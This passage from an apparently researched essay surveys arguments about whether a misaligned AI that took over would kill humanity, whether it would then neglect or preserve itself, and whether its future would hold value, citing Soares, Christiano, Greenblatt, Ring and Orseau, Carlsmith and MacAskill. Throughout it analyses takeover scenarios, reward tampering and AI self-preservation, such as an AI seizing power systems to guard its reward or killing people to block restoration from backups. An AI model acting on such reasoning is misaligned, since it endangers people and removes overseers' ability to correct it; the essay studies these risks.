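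People could also be a threat, because after building one superintelligence they might build another that could seriously rival the first. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill everyone than to watch everyone forever. Some commenters on his post disagree. One suggests that the AI could destroy our technology instead, since eight billion people without computers would not build a rival any time soon, though many would starve without modern supply chains. Another argues that the AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every living person, and that running them would not cost much more than feeding the person.

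### What it would cost to spare us

Paul Christiano, the former head of language model alignment on OpenAI's safety team (Fortune, 2023), replied to Soares that a takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, with "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He also thinks Soares explains poorly why the figure should be 50% rather than 1%.

Christiano guesses that killing people would gain an AI "something like 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion" of its eventual resources. Sparing people would set the AI back mainly by delaying it. An AI that built its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, which Christiano considers a more plausible cause of death than a shell around the Sun. Keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year, which is almost nothing to an AI that expects to spend billions of years using the resources of other galaxies.

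He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and a billionth is about $100,000. Human societies spend far more than $100 a year on preserving the environment, and on respecting gods that most of the people involved are fairly sure don't exist.

Yudkowsky similarly estimates that an AI would give up very little by sparing humanity, but he concludes that it wouldn't do so. The Earth intercepts about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light. He compares asking an AI to let that light through with asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, which he says Arnault would refuse. But his claim in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* is about superintelligences that "don't care about you", and a billionaire who cared even slightly about the person asking might well give them $77. The two men mostly disagree about whether an AI would care about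 humans.

Let c be the share of its resources that an AI would give up by sparing us, and let w be the value it places on our survival, as a fraction of the value it places on everything it could get. It spares us when

w > c

If c is a billionth, even a very faint concern for people is enough for the AI to spare them. But a faint dislike of people could likewise be enough for it to kill them, since it would lose almost nothing by acting on either.

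An impatient AI would lose much more from a delay. If it values anything it gets a year late at 1 percent less, a month's delay reduces the value by about one part in 1,200, which is nearly a million times more than a billionth. Ryan Greenblatt discusses such AIs in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, and adds that an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

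Competition between AIs could also make them less willing to spare humans. If two AIs are at war, a delay of a few days to spare us would barely reduce the total resources available to them, but it may decide which of them gets everything. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He also worries about weak AIs that kill to make their threats believable, or because they can't keep people under control otherwise. An AI might also value something for its own sake that conflicts with our survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. He thinks each of these is more likely than an AI that doesn't care about us at all and kills us for resources. Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

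### Whether a little concern would be enough

Christiano expects an AI's preferences to form messily, and he can think of many ways it might come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He could accept putting the chance of this as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent. Training would probably not remove such a weak concern, because the AI would give up so little by acting on it.

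An AI might spare humans without caring about them in particular. Another commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI trained on human culture could learn a general respect for other beings' boundaries. It would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would respect the boundaries of those already here, as it would if they were octopus people.

Soares thinks that making an AI care about us even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it share our values completely. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he doubts that this would help the humans who already exist. People who want to preserve nature might one day redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer, which would make it quite unlike the nature they started with. An AI that liked something about us could similarly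 replace us with a version it liked better. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines crude simulated people who tell the AI "amazing work!!!" around the clock. *Niceness is unnatural*, also by Soares, argues that human kindness is full of particular details, and that a very different mind would probably fill in those details in ways we wouldn't recognise as kind.

This argument is strongest for an AI that treats people as raw material for something it would like more. But people don't usually care about their friends that way, and hardly anyone would kill a friend to make one they liked more, even if they knew how. An AI that had learned not to kill people, or that cared about particular individuals, wouldn't want to replace them.

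Soares and his critics also disagree about what counts as dying. Soares counts replacement by a facsimile as death, and most people would probably agree with him. But he also says he isn't confident that humanity would have no future. It might survive in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid, and he hasn't thought much about which, because he cares more about what happens to the rest of the universe. One commenter objected that most people care a great deal about whether they and their families will be killed. The commenter wrote that saying we would almost certainly die, if that isn't true, is like a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target will kill 100 percent of humans. Soares replied that his post explains only why an indifferent AI would kill us, and that it takes a separate argument to show that an AI would be indifferent.

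### Trade

An AI that didn't care about us might still keep us alive if someone made it worthwhile. Soares doubts that humans could make it worthwhile themselves. Humans haven't replaced cows partly because we can't yet turn the material in a cow into something more useful to us. A sufficiently capable AI could turn the material in a person into a better trading partner, or into a drone that would work without getting anything in return.

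An AI that expected to meet aliens could keep humans, or scans of their brains, in case the aliens wanted to buy them. Soares finds this plausible, but says we would then owe our survival to the aliens' compassion rather than to any bargain we had made.

Christiano has a stranger suggestion. Other civilisations could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes that it has defeated its creators, and then reward it with real resources if it treats them well. An AI that had really won couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. Suppose it gives this a probability of q, and the reward would be a share b of everything it could otherwise hope to get. Sparing people pays, roughly, when

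q × b > c

If c is a billionth and the reward is a thousandth, the AI should spare us if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is more than one in a million. The AI might also reason that minds like its own in distant parts of the universe tend to choose as it does, so if it helps with other beings' goals, that is evidence that those minds will help with its own. Soares says this last idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

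Soares's main objection to all these schemes is that someone has to want humans in particular enough to spend resources on them. A civilisation with resources to spare could use them for countless other things, and he sees no reason why it would choose us over giant gold obelisks. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes makes a similar point about aliens. Kind aliens might be just as pleased with a trillion happy beings of some other species, so kindness wouldn't be enough unless they also minded that humans specifically were gone.

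### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 percent of people would die on average, and that there would be about a 25 percent chance of human extinction within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains or turns them into software against their will, so replacing people with more agreeable copies would count as killing them.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone |
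|---|---|
| Industrial growth after the takeover | 15% |
| The takeover itself, or the AI's efforts to keep power | 5%, if industrial growth doesn't |
| A wish to kill people or to change them drastically | 4% |

These add up to roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the average is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and much depends on his guess that there is about an 85 percent chance an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from its own concern or from trade. He also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, so the chance that the motive exists and is sufficient is about 70 percent. The commenter who imagined the simulated admirers won't go above 10 to 15 percent for the existence of the motive. Using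 15 percent in the same calculation lowers the result to 12 percent and makes extinction much more likely.

People who survived an AI takeover might still have poor lives. Keeping people alive in a shelter takes fewer resources than preserving the Earth, so an AI that cared only slightly about us might boil the oceans and move us into a shelter.

### Routes that need no AI with a fatal goal

In the scenarios so far, one or more AIs kill everyone while pursuing their own ends. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe other possibilities in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They define an omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans, and give a story for each of five categories: omnicides that no one intended, and those intended by a state, an institution, individuals, or an AI.

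In the unintentional story, robots gain legal rights and take over nearly all paid work. People no longer matter much as customers or voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining humans starve. No robot needs the goal of killing everyone or taking over the world. The story still includes some intentional killing, because when some humans turn to violence to regain control, the machines kill them "as pests".

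In the story about states, governments program their drones to attack automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines, and each response crosses another line until the war is global. In the story about an institution, a robotics company vaccinates its own staff and then releases a pathogen, hoping to bargain with the vaccine. In the story about individuals, terrorists practise their attack in a simulated world until it works. Like ChaosGPT, the AIs in these three stories may only be following instructions.

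The stories are illustrations, and Critch and Tsimerman don't say how likely any of them is. The stories also make a better case for mass death than for extinction. The drone war kills almost all humans, the pathogen kills most, and the terrorists kill "most or all". Killing the last few million people, scattered over islands and mountains, would probably require someone to keep trying after civilisation had collapsed. The AI in the fifth story could do that. It wins a war with the help of human allies, keeps the survivors entertained while its robots learn to run the economy, and then harvests the people along with the rest of the living world.

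### What happened to horses

Horses lost most of their economic value without dying out. The United States had about 26.5 million horses around 1920 and 6.7 million in 2023, so about a quarter of the peak number remained a century after cars and tractors took over their work. The same proportional fall today would reduce the country's human population from 340 million to about 85 million, roughly what it was in 1906. That would be a catastrophe if it happened through killing or hunger, but it might not involve any early deaths if it happened over a century because people had fewer children.

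But when cars replaced horses, people stayed in charge of both. Soares points out that the horses still around after they stopped being useful are there because some people enjoy having them. After an AI takeover, nobody else would be in charge to feel that way about us, so the AI would have to feel it itself or expect someone else to give it something in return for keeping us alive. Horses also need the same air and water as their owners, which limits how much people can damage the environment without noticing. Machines could fill the air with something poisonous to humans and carry on working. Humans might also build a rival AI, a threat that horses never posed to cars.

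The comparison does hold in one respect, since usefulness can protect a species for a while. The number of horses was still rising steeply when cars were new, and armies used more than a million American horses and mules in the First World War. An AI that needed people to repair its power stations would have a similar reason to keep them alive until robots could do the work.

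## Whether the AI would then die out as well

Even if an AI's robots could run every power station, the AI would still have to direct them to do it. The second claim, taken literally, implies that the AI would instead take control of its reward, set the number as high as it goes, and neglect everything else, including the fans that cool its processors. People who find this plausible often have a drug addict in mind. But an AI that breaks down gets no more reward, so one that wants reward tomorrow as well as today has a reason to look after itself.

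### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau work out what several kinds of agent would do if they could fool themselves. They imagine a "delusion box" that can change an agent's observations before they reach it. At every step the agent gives the box a program to run and also acts on the outside world. At first the box passes all observations through unchanged.

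Their agents are all variants of AIXI, a theoretical reward-maximiser that considers every environment a computer program could describe. No real computer could run AIXI. The agents have different goals, which determine what they do with the box.

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box | What it does if it can also be destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | High reward | Sets its reward to 1 for ever | Acts as if its only task were to survive |
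| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as success | Shows itself those observations | Looks for somewhere safe to use the box, or pursues the real goal |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation | Makes its observations predictable | Protects itself, but makes errors whenever it looks at the world |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations it didn't expect | Mostly leaves it alone | Protects itself so that it can go on learning |

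The RL agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Using the box is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), because even in a world without the box it can't earn more than 1 a step. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

P > 1 / (2 − r)

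If honest work brings a reward of 0.8, the agent gives in by the time it is 83 percent sure. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. It also looks for ways to keep other kinds of agent out of the box, since a knowledge-seeking agent has very specialised aims.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the RL agent either stays intact or becomes a "simpleton", which repeats one action forever and makes the box report a reward of 0. An intact agent that understands its situation perfectly uses the box to get a reward of 1 at every step, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact. Ring and Orseau conclude that it would behave identically to a "survival agent", whose only task is to preserve its original code. The RL agent would therefore protect its code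 even though it already gets the maximum reward.

The RL agent differs from an addict because it has to fake only its reward, so it can still reason and see the rest of the world as it is. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe, so they can't see real dangers. Ring and Orseau call the prediction-seeker's position a "cruel dilemma", because it needs information to live longer but makes prediction errors while gathering it. They suspect that it would find the box quite appealing. Of the four agents, it seems the most likely to die through neglect.

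The RL agent's behaviour also depends on the simpleton, an agent that can't choose any further actions, getting no reward. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an agent that can get more reward by turning itself into a simpleton than in any other way, so a reward maximiser would do it. An AI that believed a simple program could collect full reward for ever in a safe place might replace itself with that program. If the place turned out not to be safe, nothing would be left that could repair the damage.

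### Rewards below zero

An agent may also have a reason to seek its own death. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning that it will observe nothing more and take no more actions. If AIXI gives 50 percent to one possible observation and 30 percent to the only other, the missing 20 percent is, on this interpretation, its estimated chance of death.

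An agent of this kind provably treats death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Nobody has to program this in, because the missing probability adds nothing to the agent's expected reward.

If an agent counts death as a reward of 0, whether it prefers to die depends on the alternatives. Suppose it can choose between a job with a reward of 0.6 per step, a job with a reward of 0.2, and certain death. It takes the first job, and death is its last choice. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward they have set, the jobs' rewards become −0.4 and −0.8, but death still counts as 0, so the agent chooses to die. Ordinarily, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change an ideal agent's choices. Martin and colleagues prove that an ideal agent that counts death as 0 and knows how its surroundings work avoids certain death when rewards can't be negative and seeks it when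 they are all negative.

Something similar can happen in an ordinary game. A designer might deduct 1 point per step to make an agent hurry towards a prize worth 10. If the prize is 20 steps away, fetching it leaves the agent with −10. If there is also a pit 3 steps away and falling in ends the game, jumping in leaves it with −3, so an agent that has learned to get the best score will jump.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device. An AI with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. They admit that such an AI would itself be dangerous. For instance, it might expect people to restore it from a backup, and killing everyone would be one way to prevent that. The AI would then cause human extinction and end its own existence on purpose, which would make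 both claims literally true. But it would receive a negative reward for every step it spent on the plan, and deleting the backups would probably be quicker.

AIXI itself has to learn how dangerous its surroundings are, and it learns this badly. The only event that could show it that a risk of death was real would be its own death, after which it can't learn anything. Suppose it starts with equal belief in two worlds, one perfectly safe and one with a 1 percent chance of death at each step, and they look the same in every other way. If it survives 100 steps, its belief in the dangerous world falls to

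0.99<sup>100</sup> / (1 + 0.99<sup>100</sup>) ≈ 0.27

After 500 steps, the probability the AI assigns to the dangerous world falls to less than 1 percent, even if that world is the real one. An AI that had neglected its cooling fans and been lucky could conclude that fans don't matter. One that had always looked after them would be less likely to make this mistake, because surviving with good fans is little evidence of what would happen without them. Martin and colleagues make the same point about an agent that never jumps off a cliff and so goes on believing that the jump would kill it. A real AI could also learn about fans the way people do, by watching other machines break down.

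It is uncertain how much we can conclude from this. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to view the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. Hutter co-wrote both papers. Martin and colleagues also warn that agents people can build may behave differently. But the lesson about negative rewards doesn't depend on AIXI, as the pit example shows.

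### What upkeep is worth

Most discussions of self-neglect concern an agent with positive rewards. Suppose it earns 1 a step if it idles, with a 1 percent chance of breaking down for good at the end of each step. It could spend some of its effort on upkeep instead, which would reduce its reward to 0.9 and the chance of a breakdown to 0.01 percent. If r is the reward per step, f is the chance of failure and γ is the discount factor, the expected total is

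r / (1 − γ × (1 − f))

| Discount factor γ | Idling | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 100 | 9,000 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 89.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.80 |

The agent that values all its future reward equally does 90 times better by maintaining itself than by idling. The agent with a discount factor of 0.5 does slightly better by idling, so it doesn't maintain itself. The two choices are equally good at a discount factor of about 0.918, where a reward eight steps away counts for roughly half as much as one now.

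How patient that makes the agent depends on the length of a step. If a step is a year, an agent with a factor of 0.918 cares a good deal about the next decade, but if a step is a second, even an agent with a factor of 0.9999 gives only half weight to a reward just under two hours away, so it would have little reason to build a power station.

An AI too short-sighted to maintain its own hardware would also see little point in a long plan to take over the world. An AI that beat humanity by preparing for years has already shown that it will give up something now for a much later reward, which is also what upkeep requires. An AI might still take over and then neglect its upkeep if it was short-sighted but had a chance to win quickly, or if it altered itself after winning. But altering itself needn't make it careless. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt,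 Filan and colleagues, 2016) considers the worry that an agent might swap its goal for a trivial one. Such an agent could then devote itself entirely to survival.

The example also overstates the benefit of idling. It assumes that upkeep lowers the reward, as it might for an agent still doing a job. But an RL agent with a delusion box gets a reward of 1 whatever its robots are doing, so upkeep raises its undiscounted total from 100 to 10,000. Even the agent with a discount factor of 0.5 does very slightly better with upkeep. People idle because effort is unpleasant, but an AI that wants only reward has no reason to avoid effort that leaves its reward unchanged.

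Bengio and colleagues therefore expect an AI that has tampered with its reward to make sure its computer keeps getting electricity and new parts. They think this could lead it to take control of much of human society and its infrastructure, so a wireheading AI could end up running and guarding large power and supply systems.

If we subtract 2 from every reward in the original example, idling becomes better than upkeep. The reward per step is now −1 for idling and −1.1 for upkeep, so the undiscounted totals are −100 and −11,000. Upkeep now only prolongs the negative rewards, and the agent would do better still to shut down at once and get 0.

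### Other ways for it to end

An AI with the goal of surviving may still die out. Processors wear out, and making new ones takes mines, chemical plants and some of the most complicated factories in the world, all of which currently need people. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, allows that AI may need a biological civilisation to support it, but finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need one.

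An AI that killed everyone before it could do the work it relied on them for would have limited time to learn how. If it had a million processors, a tenth of those still working failed each year, and it needed at least a thousand to keep going, it would last about 66 years without new ones, provided the electricity held out. A superintelligence might build a working chip factory in that time, and would probably have foreseen the problem and waited. A less capable system might do neither. If an AI like ChaosGPT helped someone release a pathogen that killed everyone, the AI could easily be running on a rented server that lost power within weeks.

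War could destroy the AI too. Garrett suggests that rival groups will use AI as a weapon before it becomes superintelligent, and that the speed of its decisions could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both biological and artificial civilisation. AIs with conflicting goals could also fight each other after a takeover. Bengio and colleagues think that superintelligences might cooperate more easily than humans do, because they could communicate quickly and perhaps inspect each other's workings. That would make a war between them less likely, but it would not protect anyone left out of their agreement.

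The AI might also stop once it had achieved its goal. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and after that no future is worth more to it than any other, so it has no reason either to destroy itself or to maintain itself. "Destroy humanity" is a task of this kind, and an AI that had completed it might stop there. ChaosGPT's list also included "attain immortality", which would have given it a reason to continue. An agent that couldn't be sure it had finished would also have a reason to keep checking, and therefore to keep existing. If it cared about nothing else, it would keep looking even if it thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that somebody was still alive in a bunker.

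### What selection would leave behind

Even if most AIs neglected themselves, those that didn't might survive and spread. Suppose 999 separate AIs idle and one more maintains itself, with the failure rates from the upkeep example. After 1,000 steps, the expected number of idle AIs still running is 0.04, and the one that maintains itself has about a 90 percent chance of having survived. If it can copy itself, its copies can replace the AIs that failed.

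This is natural selection, which can happen even if no AI wants to survive, but it requires several AIs that differ from one another and whose copies or descendants resemble them. If a single AI controls everything, as Soares expects, there may be no careful rival to replace it when it fails. Selection could still act on its parts, since software that gets itself copied and repaired will become more common than software that doesn't. But parts that spread while harming the whole can also kill it, as cancers do.

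*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that an advanced AI could, in a single generation, design a successor that has little in common with it. An AI that maintained itself carefully could therefore produce a successor that didn't, though it would usually have a reason to avoid this. The paper models how AIs' success at designing and propagating descendants shapes later generations, but it leaves out communication between AIs and any adjustment of their designs to what others do. Those omissions matter to the question of whether a population of AIs would fight.

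Heylighen objects that selection works differently on AI. Natural selection made animals selfish because each had to survive and reproduce. People select AIs for being useful, which tends to make them submissive and eager to please. He sees nothing in this process that would make them want to dominate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise describes training towards an objective as the most obvious selection pressure on today's most powerful systems.

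That is a fair description of the present, but it depends on people doing the selecting. Without them, being useful to people would no longer help an AI spread. If everyone died tomorrow, the power would probably fail before selection could change the machines people had chosen. More capable machines might change soon enough. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that people and programs can rewrite and recombine software far faster than genes change.

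While humans survive, selection needn't favour purely selfish AIs either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AIs that spend some of their resources on serving humans and AIs that spend everything on copying themselves. Selection can favour a mixture of the two behaviours, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone. Under other conditions, it favours not serving humans at all, even when AIs can't restore their own lineages.

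The model measures growth compounded over many periods, so a careful type of AI can outgrow a reckless one. For example, a reckless type might double its numbers every year for nine years, then lose 99.9 percent of them in a disaster in the tenth. Over the decade, its numbers are multiplied by 2<sup>9</sup> × 0.001, or about 0.5. A careful type might grow by only 20 percent a year but lose only half its numbers in the same disaster, which multiplies them by 1.2<sup>9</sup> × 0.5, or about 2.6. If this pattern repeats for enough decades, only the careful type is left.

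However, selection doesn't favor the careful AIs until the disaster strikes. If the two types start out equal in number, about 99 percent of the AIs are reckless just before then. The reckless AIs may already have taken over the power stations that the careful ones needed, and there may be no careful ones left to recover. So selection makes it more likely that any AIs still running long after human extinction will be good at maintaining themselves, but it can't guarantee that there will be any.

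### The silence of the galaxy

Some people look for evidence in astronomy. The universe is 13.8 billion years old and our galaxy contains many planets, so other civilisations may have built AI long before us. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, repeats an estimate that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in 500,000 years. An AI that spread like this should have reached us or left visible traces, but astronomers have found nothing, a puzzle called the Fermi paradox. We would expect to find nothing if AIs usually destroyed their makers and then themselves.

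Raiden (2016), in *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, proposes roughly that an AI might have a goal that contradicts itself or stops making sense as the AI learns more about the world. In this account, most such AIs would crash, but a few might become very powerful first and then destroy both themselves and the civilisation that built them.

A commenter replies that an AI could launch simple self-copying probes before it went wrong, and that a single success would be enough to fill the galaxy. Raiden answers that most goals don't require such probes, and that an unstable AI would probably destroy itself before it could build them. Who is right depends heavily on how many AIs there have been. If there were 100,000 and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of sending out a successful probe, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000. If there were only three and each had a 20 percent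 chance, we would still find the galaxy empty about half the time.

Garrett puts the disaster earlier. He thinks AI could end technical civilisations within 100 to 200 years, before they have settled other planets, and he tests this with the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals. He takes 0.1 a year for the rate at which suitable planets form and, optimistically, 0.1 for the fraction of them that produce a technical civilisation. If each civilisation lasts L years, the number at any one time is

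N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L

With L between 100 and 200, N is one or two civilisations, few enough for us to have missed the others. But Garrett also reports that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller than his optimistic fraction. If the fraction is one in a million, N would be only 0.1 even if each civilisation lasted a million years. In that case, AI would not be the reason we have detected no other civilisations.

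Garrett's explanation of the silence from other civilisations also works only if the machines die along with their makers. He notes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to exploring space, so an AI that killed its makers and survived would make the silence harder to explain. This problem would not arise if nuclear war destroyed civilisations before they built superintelligence, but then the silence would not be evidence of how long a superintelligence lasts after killing its makers.

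There are many other explanations. Naudé counts more than 75 proposals, and discusses one in which every civilisation hides because any other might attack it. If so, the galaxy could be full of old AIs that are hiding. One of Raiden's commenters suggests that AIs might spread at almost the speed of light and kill everyone they reach. We would then see nothing until they arrived, and only civilisations they hadn't yet reached would be left to wonder why they see no others.

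The silence is evidence against the idea that AIs commonly arise and then spread visibly across the galaxy. It doesn't show whether they die out, because an AI can last without spreading. Cohen's reward-seeker might want the energy of other stars to make its reward a little safer, but one that saw distant copies of itself as a threat might stay on its own planet. From Earth, we couldn't distinguish a planet where such an AI had guarded its reward for a billion years from one where nothing had ever lived.

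## Whether an AI that outlived us could do anything worthwhile

An AI could survive for a billion years guarding its reward, and most people would still call its future a waste. Whether another AI's future would be better depends on what that AI wanted and on how much a future can lack and still be worth having.

### What one missing value could do

Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument for pessimism in *Value Is Fragile*, an essay from 2009. He claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He doesn't mean that it has to contain humans. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who traded goods we can't imagine and enjoyed things we could never understand. He expects a good future to look like that, but only if whoever shapes it wants something of the kind. His argument has roughly four steps:

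1. People value many different things, including pleasure, novelty, knowledge, love and contact with reality.
2. Some of these matter so much that a future without just one of them would be almost worthless.
3. We have these values because of the particular way we evolved, so a mind with a different origin won't have them unless somebody puts them there.
4. A powerful agent will shape the future to suit the values it has, and nothing will restore the ones it lacks.

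The essay's examples mostly support the second step. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wanted pleasant feelings but didn't care what caused them might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that didn't value experience might make real discoveries that no conscious being enjoyed, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether that is possible.

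An AI could learn without ever getting bored, because learning requires trying new things only for a while. If an agent has 1,000 possible ways to spend a day, learns exactly how good each one is by trying it once, and expects to last a million days, it should spend the first 1,000 days trying everything and the other 999,000 repeating the best. A person would want a change even after learning that every other option was worse. Yudkowsky thinks this wish for novelty is a peculiarity of how we evolved, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI wouldn't acquire it just by being intelligent.

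Commenters on the essay disputed the third step by pointing to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which judged positions using a formula with about 8,000 parts. If somebody had deleted the formula, programmers could have built an equivalent one knowing only that the machine was supposed to win. The commenters suggested that human values might likewise be details that any successful species would reinvent. Another commenter replied that if Deep Blue had loved those parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster for it. That seems closer to our situation, since people don't love their friends as a way of spreading their genes.

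Another objection is that even a paperclip maximiser wouldn't be dull, because it would have to master space travel, nuclear fusion and taking planets apart. Arun suspected something similar. These feats would be impressive, but there might be nobody to see them, and the maximiser would drop any science that stopped leading to more paperclips.

The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether he thought the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks lucky to us because we judge it by the values it gave us. His answer is consistent, but by the same reasoning a paperclip maximiser could judge our best possible future to be almost worthless.

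### Whether other people would fail the same test

People also differ from one another, so the argument may count against futures that humans would shape. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this problem in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). He quotes Yudkowsky's stronger claim that if we had an exact definition of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it slightly, the value of the future would fall off rapidly.

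The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has found concerns what happens to a nearly correct goal in extreme cases. Restaurants with long queues tend to have good food, so a visitor can do well by looking for a queue. But an all-powerful agent that wanted the longest possible queue wouldn't need good food to create one. It might line up the whole human race outside a locked door. We can infer very little about the longest possible queue from the fact that queues and good food go together among real restaurants.

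Human values might diverge in the same way. Some of Carlsmith's friends wouldn't mind repeating a perfect experience for ever, or living in a machine that simulated a good life. Yudkowsky's argument implies that if they still felt this way after careful reflection, giving one of them control of the universe would destroy nearly all its value. Utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible agree about most everyday questions with utilitarians who only want to prevent suffering. But with unlimited power, those who want happiness would fill the universe with bliss, while those who want to prevent suffering might prefer it empty. Even two people who wanted as much pleasure as possible might disagree slightly about what the best pleasure is, and each would then regard the other's universe as a waste.

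Taken to its limit, the argument implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future. You couldn't even trust yourself next year, because by then you might have read a book or fallen in love and come to want something slightly different. Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith believes this. Carlsmith thinks many humans would create a much better future than one full of paperclips, but he wants to know which step of the argument fails for them, because it might also fail for some AIs.

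One possible answer is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. A better answer may be that small differences aren't all alike. Katja Grace points out that Yudkowsky's examples involve very particular changes. Removing consciousness from everything is about as large a change as anyone could make, even if it takes only one line in a list of values. By contrast, an AI that liked what we like but preferred slower music would not obviously ruin anything.

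Carlsmith also suspects that much of the trouble comes from imagining a single agent that controls everything and pursues one goal to the extreme. People with different values live together tolerably well partly because none of them can do this. One commenter on his essay observes that few people would prefer a world of 800 million people to one of eight billion, even though each person would have a larger share of the power in the smaller world.

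But a balance of power among AIs wouldn't be enough to make their future good. Carlsmith imagines a complicated society of staple maximisers and thumb-tack maximisers that trade and fight with one another. This might be better than a universe of only staples or only thumb tacks, but he asks how much better, and whether humans would still be dead. For the future to be good, some of the agents with power would have to care about something worthwhile.

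### How much of the future humans might waste

An AI's future might look less bad if our own would fall far short of what it could be. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) argues that we are likely to waste most of the future's potential value even if no AI takes over. He puts humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe this century above 80 percent, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10 percent of the value of the best futures it could realistically reach.

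If those figures are exactly 80 and 10 percent, removing every risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of the best possible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an Earth without war or pollution, where a hundred billion happy people are free to live as they like. They think even this future could contain a moral disaster that its inhabitants never noticed. These people might own vast numbers of conscious digital workers and treat them as ordinary software. They might fill other planets with machines that feel bliss but never learn or achieve anything, when achievement was what mattered, or they might make the opposite mistake. They might also stay on one planet when a galaxy of good lives would have been billions of times better, and no choice they could make is safe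 on every reasonable moral view.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may work like a product. If we give it a score between 0 and 1 on each of N features, such as freedom, happiness and diversity, then

value = x<sub>1</sub> × x<sub>2</sub> × … × x<sub>N</sub>

If a future's value is the product of its scores on separate features, a future that scored 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 would have an average score of 0.78 but a value of only about 0.02. If there are five features and every score is random, the average score is 0.5 and the expected value is about 0.03.

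This model supports Yudkowsky's claim that one flaw can ruin a future, but it also applies to futures run by humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a society run by AIs could reach a nearly perfect future, if those AIs found the right moral view and wanted to act on it. Whether an AI takeover would be bad in the long run therefore depends on whether the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one, and showing that it would be flawed isn't enough. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers will still expect the AI's civilisation to be worse.

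He also thinks that if we died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. He gives roughly even odds that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. But an AI that had killed us would probably prevent both, so it would do more long-term damage than a plague that killed us, unless its own civilisation was worth something.

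People would need both the right values and the will to act on them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would reliably lead to either. If there are objective moral truths, people could learn them and find them too strange or demanding to follow. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up agreeing. An AI would have much the same difficulties, and its starting values would probably differ from ours more than ours differ from each other's.

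### People who expect a worthy successor

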